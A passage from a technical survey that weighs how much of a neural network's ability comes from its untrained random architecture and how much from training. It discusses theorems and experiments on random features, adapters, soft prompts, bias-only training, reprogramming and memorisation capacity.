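The ceiling of N also applies to the total capacity of a trained core, but training can change which functions share that capacity. A random core divides its capacity according to its architecture and global settings, whereas training can concentrate it on the functions that a task uses. The bound therefore supports this view only together with evidence that random cores divide their capacity badly. The theorems on random features provide that evidence.

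### A single neuron that random features miss

*On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) begins with an easy target, a linear function w*·x of d Gaussian inputs, where w* has length 1. If each feature is also linear, the dot product of x with a random vector, then a readout can produce only weight vectors that are linear combinations of the random ones. With at most d/2 random vectors, w* is almost certainly far from every such combination, and the mean squared error is at least 1/4. For 100 inputs, getting the error below 1/4 therefore almost certainly takes more than 50 random units, although one trained unit can compute the function exactly.

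Their main theorem concerns a single ReLU neuron, max(0, w*·x + b*), a common building block of neural networks. It makes these assumptions:

- The inputs are d independent draws from a standard bell curve.
- The predictor is a weighted sum u₁f₁(x) + … + u_r f_r(x). The features f_i come from a distribution that does not depend on the target. They may be deep networks of any architecture, provided their outputs are not exponentially large.
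- The target's weight vector w* has length d³, and its bias b* is at most 6d⁴ + 1 in size.

For some neuron of this kind, with high probability over the draw of the features, a mean squared error of 1/50 or less requires

r · max|u_i| ≥ exp(c·d) / (200 d⁴)

where c is a positive constant. Either the number of features or the largest coefficient must therefore grow exponentially with d. If the features begin with a random linear map of the input, as in an ordinary network, a suitable bias makes the result hold for every w* of that length.

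The proof adds up many ReLU neurons that share one direction w but have different thresholds, which produces a wave that oscillates rapidly along w. When w is random, the wave's average squared correlation with any function chosen beforehand shrinks exponentially with the dimension d, so a sum of fixed features can match the wave only with exponentially many terms or exponentially large coefficients. The wave is a sum of fairly few neurons, so features that matched each neuron would also match the wave. At least one neuron therefore also requires exponentially many terms or exponentially large coefficients.

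This result is compatible with Rahimi and Recht's guarantee, in which the number of units times the largest coefficient is at most a constant C. C must therefore be exponentially large for Yehudai and Shamir's neurons. Yehudai and Shamir's theorem does not rule out a modest number of features with enormous coefficients, although they conjecture that it holds without this exception. A readout with such large coefficients would be of little practical use, because even slight noise in the features would swamp its output.

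The more serious limitation is that the theorem applies only to very precise approximation. With d = 100, w* has length one million, so w*·x has a standard deviation of one million, yet the mean squared error must stay below 1/50. Yehudai and Shamir show that w* can be shorter if the required accuracy is higher. At length 1, their argument rules out only errors that shrink as a power of d, so it leaves open whether random features can approximate an ordinary neuron reasonably well.

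### Counting features by degree

*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) analyses which functions a readout can fit using random features. It assumes inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, N weight vectors drawn at random with no preferred direction, and unlimited data, so any remaining error comes from the features. A target function on the sphere splits into a constant, a linear part, a quadratic part and so on. When N lies well between d^k and d^(k+1), the best readout recovers the parts up to degree k and misses all higher ones, up to an error that vanishes as d grows.

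For d = 100, the count is as follows. The thresholds are rough, because the theorem describes the limit of large d.

| Degree | Independent functions of exactly that degree | Random features needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | over 100 |
| 2 | 5,049 | over 10,000 |
| 3 | 171,600 | over 1,000,000 |
| 4 | 4,416,225 | over 100,000,000 |

The middle column shows how this relates to the capacity ceiling. Since the random weights are equally likely to point in any direction, a readout cannot reliably recover one particular quadratic function unless the features can represent nearly all 5,049 of them.

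Ghorbani and colleagues tested this on a quadratic function, the sum of the squares of the first half of the inputs minus the sum of the squares of the second half. Random features did no better than a constant prediction. A two-layer network whose first-layer weights suit the function can approximate it with a number of units roughly proportional to the number of inputs.

How much of the variance a readout misses depends on the target. For a ReLU neuron with weights of length 1, the standard expansion puts about 27% of the variance above degree 1 and about 3% above degree 2. At d = 100, a thousand random features would therefore miss roughly a quarter of the variance, and a hundred thousand would miss only 3%. Random features need far more units than the single trained unit that computes this function exactly, but they still capture most of the variance. They miss all of it only if the target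 has no low-degree part, as in the quadratic example.

A wider core does not remove the limit. Ghorbani and colleagues also considered infinitely many features and found that the number of training examples then becomes the limit, with about d^(k+1) examples needed to get beyond degree k. At d = 100, even a cubic function of a single input, x₁³ − 3x₁, would require about a million examples. The limit on examples also applies to deep fully connected networks whose weights are trained but barely move from their random starting values.

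### The effect of one gradient step

A very small amount of training in the first layer can be enough to escape these limits. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, analyse a two-layer network

f(x) = (1/√N) · (a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + a_N σ(w_N·x))

with random w_i and a_i and a smooth nonlinear function σ. They first hold the output weights a_i fixed and take one gradient step on all the first-layer vectors w_i. Then they freeze the first layer and fit a new readout by ridge regression. The readout gets fresh examples, which keeps the mathematics manageable.

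At the start, the network's output is close to zero, so its error on each example is roughly the label y. The gradient for unit i is then approximately a_i times the average of y·σ′(w_i·x)·x. If we replace the slope σ′ by its average value, a constant, the change in w_i becomes

Δw_i ≈ constant · a_i · (average of y·x)

Every unit therefore moves along the same line, by an amount proportional to its output weight. The average of y·x estimates the direction of the target's linear part. The new weight matrix is the old random matrix plus a rank-one "spike", about the simplest structure a matrix can have, which points towards the target.

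Ba and colleagues let the numbers of examples, inputs and units grow in proportion. In that setting, fixed random features cannot beat the best linear model of the inputs. A training step whose size stays constant as the network grows improves on the initial features, but the result still cannot beat the best linear model. If the step size grows like √N, where N is the number of units, the updated features do beat it for certain targets that depend on a single direction in the input. The larger step makes the units respond strongly to that direction, so their nonlinearity helps fit the target.

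The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs and a target generated by an idealised rule. The first step also relies on the target having a linear part. Without one, the average of y·x is close to zero and gives the units no useful direction. Ba and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent may take a long time to align with some targets. Later theorists extended the analysis to several steps, and *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) concludes from this work that even one step can produce meaningful features.

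However, full training does not guarantee that a network learns features. Whether it does depends on width and scaling, and *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (2026) describes a setting in which the features often remain as they were at initialisation. An auditor therefore cannot assume that every trained weight matrix differs in a useful way from a random one.

### Random and pretrained RoBERTa

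A more direct test of what pretraining adds is to fit the same kind of adapter to a pretrained model and a random one. In *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, Zeng and Lee (2023) fitted LoRA adapters of equal rank to a pretrained and a randomly initialised copy of RoBERTa-base, a language model with 110 million weights. They then tested both on eight English tasks from the GLUE benchmark. The scores below are accuracies in per cent, except the last two rows, which are correlations.

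| Task | Random, rank 2 | Random, rank 6 | Pretrained, rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2: is a film review positive? | 77.5 | 79.9 | 95.0 |
| QQP: do two questions ask the same thing? | 76.1 | 76.8 | 89.1 |
| MRPC: do two sentences mean the same? | 69.1 | 69.6 | 89.2 |
| QNLI: does a sentence answer a question? | 62.7 | 63.2 | 92.8 |
| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? | 54.2 | 54.2 | 78.0 |
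| MNLI: does it follow, contradict or neither? | 52.3 | 54.4 | 86.1 |
| CoLA: is a sentence grammatical? | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.632 |
| STS-B: how similar are two sentences? | 0.213 | 0.210 | 0.907 |

The pretrained model scores higher in every comparison, and tripling the adapter rank barely helps the random model. Always giving the more common answer would score about 68% on MRPC and about 53% on RTE, so the random model has learned very little on those tasks. It does much better on the film reviews in SST-2, where its improvement over the guessing score of 50% is about 60% of the pretrained model's, probably because individual words such as "dull" reveal much of the answer. The tasks with the largest gaps generally require a model to relate two sentences or judge grammar.

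These gaps measure the benefit of pretraining on text, but they do not isolate the effect of the core. Randomly initialising the whole model also replaces the pretrained token vectors, and standard LoRA leaves the token table frozen, so some of the difference may come from the input encoding. The comparison also lacks a third model with all its weights trained on only each task's own examples. MRPC and RTE have only a few thousand training examples each, so such a model might do badly too. If it did, the random model's low scores would reflect a lack of text as much as an untrained core.

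Zeng and Lee's theory also shows how much the result depends on the adapter's size. They prove that LoRA adapters whose rank is half the network's width, together with trained biases, can turn a random transformer into any other transformer of the same size, under simplifying assumptions that include removing skip connections. Half the width of RoBERTa-base is 384, while the experiment used ranks up to 6. By contrast, they prove that if the first layer of a random fully connected network stays frozen, no training of the later layers can exactly reproduce even a one-layer target. This second proof rules out an exact match but puts no lower bound on the error.

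### A random core beside a slice of Gemma

*Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) makes the comparison with a much larger core and tasks outside language. Bektursun took six consecutive layers from Gemma 4 31B, an open language model from Google, froze their 2.93 billion weights and trained an interface around them to process strings of bits. The control, FrozenRandom-GPT2, was a six-layer transformer of the same width, with about 2.08 billion frozen random weights, initialised as in the older model GPT-2.

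The tasks were copying, binary addition and Rule 90, in which each new cell is the XOR of its two neighbours. The table gives the share of wrong bits at length 30, using the best checkpoint from each training run. Guessing would give 0.5. The last column shows the best result from a small network that Bektursun trained from scratch on the task.

| Task | Random core, two draws | Frozen Gemma layers | Small trained network |
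|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.283 and 0.308 | 0.181 | 0.068 (transformer) |
| Binary addition | 0.380 and 0.379 | 0.209 | 0.195 (LSTM) |
| Rule 90 | 0.474 and 0.493 | 0.252 | 0.164 (transformer) |

On Rule 90, the random core stays close to chance, and its training loss hardly moves in 50,000 steps. Length 30 is longer than the training sequences for this task, but the two random cores also get 42% and 46% of the bits wrong at length 10, where the Gemma layers make no errors, so length does not explain the failure. The size of the trained part does not explain the gap either. On copying, three Gemma layers with only 113,000 trained weights around them have an error of 0.225, lower than either random core.

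Bektursun concludes that architecture alone is not enough. The results support this for the random core and interface in the experiment, but the control differs from Gemma in architecture as well as training. The interface includes a fixed component that adjusts the inputs to match the statistics of Gemma's activity on English prose, and nothing suggests that those statistics suit a random GPT-2. Bektursun also used only two random draws and did not tune the training settings for each task.

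The small trained networks complicate the case for pretraining, but not for training in general. They beat the Gemma layers on all three tasks at length 30, so these tasks don't require weights learned from text. On another task, associative recall, the Gemma layers had an error of about 0.05, while the small trained transformer was near chance. Which kind of training helps therefore depends on the task.

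Bektursun's robot simulations show equally large differences between tasks. In one cube-manipulation task, a single pretrained Gemma layer succeeded 60% of the time on average, although one of three runs fell to zero. A random layer of the same design succeeded about 1% of the time. On another manipulation task, the pretrained layer succeeded 97% of the time and the random layer 87%. An auditor using the random layer as a null model would attribute nearly all the success on the first task to learned computation, but only 10 percentage points on the second.

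### Trained encodings and poor initial scales

The theorems on random features assume that the features are fixed before anyone sees the task, so they stop applying once the input encoding can change. If a trained matrix E transforms the input before it reaches the random units, unit i computes σ(w_i·Ex), which depends on the task even though w_i is still random.

The output of Yehudai and Shamir's single neuron depends only on w*·x. If the encoding E projects every input onto the direction w*, each random unit receives a multiple of w*·x plus its own random bias. This reduces the 100-dimensional problem to approximating a bent line in one dimension, which a modest number of random units can do. The encoding needs only about 100 numbers to specify w*. Ghorbani and colleagues similarly recommend drawing random features along the few directions that matter, if someone knows them. Zeng and Lee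 cite a proof that changing only the input can adapt a random two-layer network to classify one simple kind of data almost perfectly.

This reply is sound, but it concedes part of the view it answers, because w* has to be found and in practice gradient descent finds it. The encoding plays the same role as the spike in Ba and colleagues' first layer, but outside the core. Targets that depend on many directions need a larger encoding. If E has at least as many outputs as the first layer has units, it can in general reproduce the effect of any first-layer weights, so freezing that layer imposes no restriction. The separation theorems therefore give strong evidence against systems in which only the readout is trained, but little evidence about random transformers with trained token vectors.

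A second reply is that an experiment with a random core may fail because the weights have the wrong scale, not because useful computation requires training. For example, attention usually divides its scores by the square root of the head's width, but Gemma's does not. Trained weights can compensate for this, but with random weights the scores become so large that each position attends almost entirely to one other position. Bektursun therefore decided that a randomly initialised copy of the Gemma layers was not a fair control and used the random GPT-2 design instead.

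Yet on Rule 90, the rejected core did better on the shorter sequences. Its error at length 10 was 0.278, compared with 0.422 and 0.462 for the replacement, although all three were near chance at length 30. The cause is unclear because the two designs differ in several ways. But a null model whose error can change this much between two random designs should be tested with more than one setting. A fair test of a random transformer would include the kind of tuning that reservoirs routinely get.

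Another control would be to shuffle the entries within each pretrained weight matrix. This would keep the weights' values, and therefore their scale, but remove the arrangement that training produced. If the shuffled core did as badly as FrozenRandom-GPT2 with the same interface, the scale of the individual weights could not explain the pretrained layers' advantage, and the case for learned structure would be much stronger.

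## The view that the division depends on what is allowed to be trained

On a third view, no fixed share of a model's performance comes from its architecture, because the share changes with which part of the model is trained. The other two views, that untrained architectures already contain useful computation and that training creates the computation that matters, both suggest that it should be possible to say roughly how much comes from each.

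None of the papers behind this view states it in full. The claim that the division has no fixed value is an inference from Zhong and Andreas's scores from training different parts of a model, Hsu and Lai's theorem on soft prompts, and work by other researchers who trained only biases or only the border around an image.

### The sum for ten-digit addition

On retrieval, the learned computation was either large or zero, depending on which part of the model was trained. Zhong and Andreas's scores for ten-digit addition show the same effect in more detail. The table uses their results at width 1,024, where a fully trained model scores 100%.

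| Trained part | Score with random core | Learned computation |
|---|---|---|
| Readout | 27.3% | 72.7 points |
| Token vectors and readout | 48.5% | 51.5 points |
| Input encoding | 100% | 0 points |
| Input encoding and readout | 100% | 0 points |

So training the core accounts for about 73 points if only the readout may be trained, and for none if the embeddings may be trained too. The position vectors alone account for 51.5 points, since the second and last rows differ only in those vectors. They probably matter so much because each digit of the answer depends on digits at particular places in the two numbers, and random position vectors make those places hard to find.

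Strictly, the 72.7 points should be attributed to the core and the input encoding together, because full training adjusts both. Isolating the core's contribution would require another model with a trained core and readout but a frozen random encoding. If that model also scored 100%, training either component would be enough to solve the task, and it would make no sense to ask which one was responsible for the fully trained model's success.

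The width matters as well. At width 16, with the input encoding and readout trained, the learned computation is 41 points instead of none.

### A soft prompt for a random attention layer

The addition experiment changed the vectors for every token. Hsu and Lai keep the input encoding and readout fixed and change only the n prompt vectors, p₁ to p_n, that come before the input. Their network has a single softmax attention layer with one head and no MLP. The attention matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V have fixed random Gaussian entries. In the simplest version, the input is a point x with q coordinates, which the network turns into the vector (x, 1, 0, …, 0) of width m. The output is the last coordinate of the attention result at the input's position.

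The aim is to make this layer reproduce the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a standard method from the 1960s for estimating a function from samples. Given points x₁ to x_n where the function's values y₁ to y_n are known, perhaps with some noise, it predicts the value at x by a weighted average:

f̂(x) = Σ exp(−‖x − x_i‖²/2h²) · y_i / Σ exp(−‖x − x_i‖²/2h²)

Nearby samples count most, and the bandwidth h sets how quickly their influence falls with distance.

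Softmax attention also computes a weighted average with exponential weights, so the two formulas already have the same shape. To match them, Hsu and Lai expand the square in the exponent. The term −‖x‖²/2h² is the same for every sample and cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction. The remaining exponent is

x·x_i/h² − ‖x_i‖²/2h²

which is linear in x plus a constant, and an attention score is also linear in the input. If W stands for W_Q W_Kᵀ/√m, each prompt vector must satisfy three conditions:

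1. The first q rows of W, applied to p_i, give x_i/h².
2. The next row of W, applied to p_i, gives −‖x_i‖²/2h² + β.
3. The last column of W_V, multiplied by p_i, gives y_i.

The first two make the attention score equal to the required exponent, and the third makes the layer return the right value. The input also attends to itself, which adds an unwanted term to the average. Adding β to every prompt score shrinks that term's relative weight by a factor of e^β.

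Suppose a function of one variable has the value 1 at x = 0 and 3 at x = 1, and h is 0.5. Leaving β aside, the right-hand sides of the three conditions are 0, 0 and 1 for the first prompt vector and 4, −2 and 3 for the second. For the input x = 0.25, the scores are 0 and 4 × 0.25 − 2 = −1. Softmax turns these into shares of 73% and 27%, so the output is 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 3, or about 1.54. The Nadaraya–Watson formula gives the same value.

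For each prompt vector there are q + 2 linear equations in m unknowns. They always have a solution if the q + 2 rows in them are linearly independent, which is the rank condition. With Gaussian weights and a width of at least q + 2, this holds with probability 1, because an independent random vector almost never falls in the space the others span. When there are many solutions, Hsu and Lai take the one with the smallest norm. They also extend the result to networks whose input encoding and readout are random too.

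Earlier proofs that prompts are universal let the designer choose the transformer's weights. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023), for instance, constructs a special transformer that prompts can steer to any function in a class, and also identifies failures of prompting in weaker transformers. Hsu and Lai's theorem holds for almost any random draw of the weights, which is why they conclude that, for approximation, "pretraining is optional".

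However, the prompt depends on the draw, because its vectors solve equations whose coefficients are the random weights. A prompt can therefore fit one core even though almost any other core would have worked equally well with its own prompt. So if Zhong and Andreas's trained encodings lost accuracy when researchers moved them to a new random core, that would show that the encodings fit their old core, but not that the old core was special.

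### What the prompt costs

The theorem covers functions on a smooth, bounded surface of dimension d, such as a sphere, where d is 2 even though each point has three coordinates. The function must satisfy |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖^a for some exponent a between 0 and 1. With a = 1, this means that it has a limited slope. If the n samples are random points on the surface, the mean squared error shrinks at the rate

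n^(−2a/(2a+d))

apart from a factor that is a power of log n. No method that learns such functions from n noisy samples can guarantee a faster rate.

For a = 1, the exponent is −2/(2 + d). When d = 2, the squared error falls like n^(−1/2), so halving it takes 4 times the prompt length. When d = 10, it falls like n^(−1/6), and halving it takes 2⁶ = 64 times the length. Halving the typical error takes a prompt 16 times as long in two dimensions and 4,096 times as long in ten. The proven bound also has a logarithmic factor of (log n)^(1+3d/2), which for d = 10 is the sixteenth power of log n, so the bound is very weak in ten dimensions at realistic lengths.

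The prompt vectors also grow with prompt length, because a longer prompt uses a smaller bandwidth h and the right-hand sides of the equations contain 1/h². With random attention weights and a fixed encoding, the norms are at most of the order of n^(2/(2a+d))/√m, plus a constant. For a = 1 and d = 2, the first term doubles whenever the prompt length n quadruples. A wider layer keeps the vectors smaller, but in the fully random network the norms rise again beyond a certain width.

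Each prompt vector holds one sample of the target function, so whoever builds the prompt must already have those samples. The random layer compares the input with the stored points and averages the stored values in the same way for every function. The layer is essential, but only the prompt changes from one function to another.

Hsu and Lai tested the construction on a wavy function on the surface of a sphere, with noisy samples and a width of 256. The constructed prompts did almost as well as the kernel estimator. They also trained all the weights of the same network without a prompt, and its mean squared error stayed near 1 however many samples it had. Without a prompt, the input can attend only to itself, which reduces the layer to a linear map plus a constant. The version with a fixed encoding did very well when they put a frozen random prompt in front of the input and trained the weights.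 So on this task, random weights with a suitable prompt beat trained weights without one, and training the weights worked only when the input had a prompt to attend to, even a random one.

### Training only the biases

A bias is the constant a unit adds to its weighted inputs before applying its nonlinear function. In the XOR example, a bias of −2 made the fixed unit useless only because the bias was frozen. Training that one number could have brought it back to −0.5 and made XOR learnable again.

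Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, proved a general version of this. They draw all the weights of a network with one hidden layer at random, including the readout weights, and train only the hidden biases. For any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance, a wide enough network of ReLU units almost certainly has biases that keep its output within that tolerance of the function throughout the region.

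The proof starts from an ordinary trained network that approximates the function. For each unit in that network, a very wide random layer will almost certainly contain a unit with nearly the same weights. These units get biases close to the trained values, and every other unit gets a bias so negative that its output is always zero. Bias training can therefore imitate the pruning used by Ramanujan and colleagues, except that it removes whole units instead of single connections. The widths in the proof are enormous, and Williams and colleagues say the theorem shows that suitable networks exist, not how their width scales.

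Their experiments needed much less. They took one random network with 32,000 hidden units and trained a separate set of biases for each of seven image tasks. Each task had ten classes of handwritten characters or clothing. The network performed about as well as fully trained networks of the same size on most of the tasks and clearly worse on only one, a set of cursive Japanese characters. Each set of biases has 32,000 numbers, compared with about 25 million in a fully trained network. The weights were the same for all seven tasks, so the differences between the resulting functions came entirely from the biases.

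In recurrent networks, the success of bias training depended on the scale of the random weights. Williams and colleagues trained biases so that a network would generate a repeating wave without input. When they set the scale of the recurrent weights below 1, the network produced the first peak and then went flat, whereas fully trained networks generated the wave at every scale tested. Changing a bias can alter how strongly a unit responds to its inputs, but it cannot strengthen the connections between units.

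Training can also be limited to the scales and shifts in batch normalisation, a step that brings each feature to a standard mean and spread, then rescales and shifts it. In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) did this in deep image networks with random weights and reached 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10, far more than they got by training the same number of randomly chosen weights elsewhere. About a third of the random features ended up switched off. *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers* (2023) proves that tuning the normalisation of a random network can exactly reproduce any fully connected network of width d, if the random network has roughly √d times as many parameters.

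### Reprogramming a random image network

The trained part can even lie outside the network, in its input image. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, placed a small image of a handwritten digit in the middle of a large one and trained the pixels around it. They used the same border for every digit and had the first ten of the network's thousand output labels stand for the digits 0 to 9. With this method, networks trained on ImageNet photographs identified the digits with about 95% to 98% accuracy. They did about as well when the researchers shuffled the digits' pixels, so a resemblance between digits and photographs cannot explain the result.

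With random weights, five of the six architectures scored between 10% and 45%, compared with about 10% for guessing. Elsayed and colleagues concluded that the original training is important, but they suspected that badly scaled random weights might have caused the low scores. They also did not determine whether no good border existed or the search had failed to find one.

In *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, Englert and Lazić (2022) followed up the suspicion about scale. In the standard software, the normalisation layers of an untrained network start with a recorded mean of 0 and variance of 1, so they do nothing. Englert and Lazić passed one batch of 50 noise images through each random network, let the layers record the actual means and variances, and then froze everything. They also tried blending the digit into the whole trained picture, which worked better than putting a border around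 it. The table shows accuracy on handwritten digits for the four architectures both groups used.

| Network | Trained core, Elsayed and colleagues | Random core, Elsayed and colleagues | Random core, Englert and Lazić |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.5% | 45.4% | 90.2% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 95.0% | 93.3% | 88.8% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 96.6% | 17.6% | 90.9% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 95.3% | 10.3% | 72.0% |

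For ResNet V2 101, the learned computation falls from 79 points to 6. In both cases the weights are random and the trained part is a picture. The normalisation and the way of combining the images changed together, so the table does not separate their effects. But an auditor who had relied on the 2018 figures would have credited training with much that a better-prepared random network can also do.

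Englert and Lazić also proved that reprogramming is possible in a simple setting. Their proof connects reprogramming with both the biases and the prompts. They consider a two-layer ReLU network with random weights and a task with two classes, each a noisy copy of one of two opposite corners of a high-dimensional cube. When a fixed program p is added to the input x, unit j receives w_j·x + w_j·p instead of w_j·x, and the extra term acts as a bias. If the network has no more units than inputs, the random vectors w_j are linearly independent, so some p produces any desired set of biases. Englert and Lazić choose a p that suppresses all units except those whose responses favour the right answer, which it leaves unchanged. As in Hsu and Lai's construction, random weights help because random linear equations can almost always be solved.

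Training can remove this flexibility. Englert and Lazić show that if a two-layer network trains indefinitely on data whose classes are very cleanly separated, each unit either shrinks to zero or aligns with one of two directions. In high dimensions, no program can then do better than guessing on new tasks that point the wrong way. The learned computation would then be negative, since the random core outperforms the trained one with the same trained part. They did not test this prediction experimentally.

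### Adapters as a sliding scale

The frozen weights still take part in the computation with a soft prompt or a bias, but adapters can gradually reduce their part to nothing as the adapters' rank increases. Zeng and Lee work this out exactly for networks without nonlinear functions, where each layer is a matrix and the network is the product of these matrices. The difference between this product and the target matrix can be split into components of decreasing size. If the matrices involved are invertible, adapters of rank R on each of L layers can remove the R × L largest components, and the smallest error they can reach is the size of the next one.

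In a random linear network with ten layers of width 1,000, rank-1 adapters can correct 10 of the 1,000 components, and rank-50 adapters can correct 500. At rank 100 they can correct all 1,000, so nothing remains of the original product unless the target happens to share it. For ReLU networks with trained biases, Zeng and Lee prove that, under mild conditions, adapters can match the target exactly if their rank is at least the width times the target's depth, divided by the frozen network's depth. Between rank 0 and that threshold, the main source of the behaviour shifts from the frozen network to the adapters, but no particular rank marks the change.

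### Existence, search and size

Critics of this view can object that most of its theorems only show that a suitable prompt, bias or adapter exists. It may be impossible to find, or so large that it amounts to a second model. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), a survey, notes about an earlier proof for prefix-tuning that a guarantee of approximation does not imply that training will work in practice. In Hsu and Lai's own experiments with the fully random network, prompts trained by gradient descent learned nothing useful, although the equations gave a good prompt directly. They attribute this to random weights so large that the attention scores became unmanageable for gradient methods.

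The objection about size is also serious. In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) calculated that one earlier universality construction would need a prompt of length more than 10 to the power 10⁶⁴⁰ to make a transformer as wide as the language model BERT-base remember just two short input–output pairs. They also proved two limits that apply to every transformer, whatever its weights. The number of pairs that a prompt can reliably store grows at most in proportion to its length. If the vectors cannot exceed a given norm, this number also has a ceiling that a longer prompt cannot raise, because a transformer with bounded inputs responds only gradually to changes in the prompt.

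This ceiling is consistent with Hsu and Lai's theorem, because their vectors grow without limit as the prompt gets longer, but it shows that the theorem depends on that growth. A real system with bounded vectors or limited numerical precision can follow their construction only up to some prompt length. Hsu and Lai use one vector per sample and leave open whether fewer would be enough and whether the result extends to deeper networks with MLPs and several heads.

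The objection is weaker against the experiments. Gradient descent found Zhong and Andreas's encodings, Williams and colleagues' biases and Englert and Lazić's pictures, and each was small compared with the network around it. The change from 73 points to none in ten-digit addition does not rest on an existence proof. The objection does rule out arguing from universality that a random transformer has every capability that some prompt could produce. That argument has the same weakness as the phrase "already implemented", which covers even memorised random numbers. Interpretability researchers have the same problem when they allow unrestricted maps in causal analysis.

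### Restricting and reporting the trained part

Defenders of this view can reply that researchers are free to limit which part of the model is trained and to report that choice. Once the choice is fixed, the learned computation is a definite quantity that others can measure again. The claim "Training the core adds 73 points to ten-digit addition" is incomplete, but others can check it if it includes "when only the readout is trained" and gives the width.

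Such a report should give the number of trained parameters, their location, how large they may be, the examples used to fit them, and the search method. For a random core, as for a reservoir, it should also include any adjustment of scale. The number of bits a soft prompt stores in practice has to be measured separately.

It is better to repeat the random-network control with different parts trained than to rely on one choice. If the random core falls far short of the trained model whether the auditor trains a readout, a soft prompt or the encoding, the choice hardly affects the conclusion that training the core mattered. If the gap closes once the encoding can change, as it does for addition at width 1,024, a single figure would mislead, and the auditor should report the whole range.

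The reply does not settle which restriction is right. A researcher who wants to know what a core computes on ordinary inputs has reason to keep the encoding fixed, while one who wants to know what the core could be made to do has reason to allow much more to be trained. Both can measure the same network correctly and get different answers.

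## How much information the trained part carries

When a system with a random core succeeds at a task, the trained part may account for most of the success. Researchers often respond by reporting how few parameters they trained. That number sets only a loose limit on how much information training can have added, and it doesn't show whether the core was needed. Measuring the trained part in bits gives a tighter limit, and running it without the core tests whether the core contributed.

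### Counting memorised bits

A weight stored at 32-bit precision could carry 32 bits, but training uses only a fraction of that. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the fraction in *How much do language models memorize?*, using the link between prediction and compression. If a model gives a sequence x the probability p(x), a standard compression method can use the model to write x in −log₂ p(x) bits, the code length of x, with negligible overhead. A model that has stored something about x predicts it better, so the code length falls.

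A model can give an English sentence a short code length either because it has stored that sentence or because it has learned English. Morris and colleagues therefore train models on tokens drawn independently and uniformly at random. These sequences contain no pattern to learn, so a model can bring their code length below their entropy only by storing information about them.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, apply the method to adapters. Their sequences have 64 tokens from a set of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence 704. For one sequence, the count is

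memorised bits = max(0, 704 − code length)

If training raises the probability of every correct token in a 64-token sequence from 1/2,048 to 1/2, the sequence's code length falls from 704 bits to 64, so the model has memorised 640 bits. Tan and colleagues add up the memorised bits for all training sequences, repeat this for several dataset sizes, and take the largest total as the model's capacity.

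Morris and colleagues found that GPT-style models store 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter when trained at 16-bit precision. At 32-bit precision, the average rose only to 3.83. These figures are lower bounds, since a model trained with a better method might store more. They also depend on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), for example, reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for very small transformers that had to memorise random labels.

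Tan and colleagues pretrained a model with 2.2 million weights on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then froze the model and fitted different trained parts to it. The table shows what each part stored after 256,000 training steps.

| Trained part | Trained numbers | Bits per trained number |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| Adapters on all matrices, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
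| Adapters on MLP matrices, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| Adapters on all matrices, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| Adapters on attention matrices, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| Adapters on all matrices, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| Soft prompt of 190 vectors | 36,000 | 0.19 |

Four of these trained parts are almost the same size, yet one stores sixteen times as much information as another. Part of the difference may arise because an MLP adapter changes the state at a position directly, whereas an attention adapter works through averages over earlier positions. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports a similar pattern on ordinary training data, where adapters on the attention matrices of Llama-3.1-8B learned less well than equally large adapters on its MLP matrices.

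### Adapters on random cores

Hazan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Little Rank Goes a Long Way*, fitted adapters to random cores in many kinds of network, a method they call LottaLoRA. Each adapted layer computes

output = β W h + (α/r) B A h

Here h is the layer's input, W is a frozen random matrix, A and B form an adapter of rank r, and α is a fixed scale. The number β controls how strongly the random matrix contributes. It starts at 1 and is trained separately for each layer.

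Hazan and colleagues report that the method reached at least 96% of the performance of a fully trained network on all nine of their benchmarks, while adjusting only 0.5% to 40% of the parameters. For the fully trained network, they generally trained every weight of the same architecture on the same task, without broad pretraining. Zeng and Lee compared their random model with a pretrained one, which helps explain why they found much larger gaps.

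In the table, AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a positive case above a negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Task | Random core with adapters | Fully trained | Share of parameters trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: handwritten digits | 96.8% | 98.4% | 3.7% |
| PhysioNet: deaths in intensive care (AUROC) | 0.832 | 0.836 | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10: small photographs | 87.7% | 90.8% | 38.3% |
| MolHIV: activity of molecules against HIV (AUROC) | 0.756 | 0.776 | 10.9% |
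| Subject of a paper in a citation network | 70.1% | 71.9% | 35.6% |
| Control of a simulated runner (error) | 0.0271 | 0.0272 | 37.5% |
| IMDB: is a film review positive? | 85.1% | 85.7% | 0.5% |
| Flowers-102: species of flower | 94.5% | 96.8% | 1.2% |
| WikiText-103: next token (loss) | 3.95 | 3.16 | 0.3%, without token vectors |

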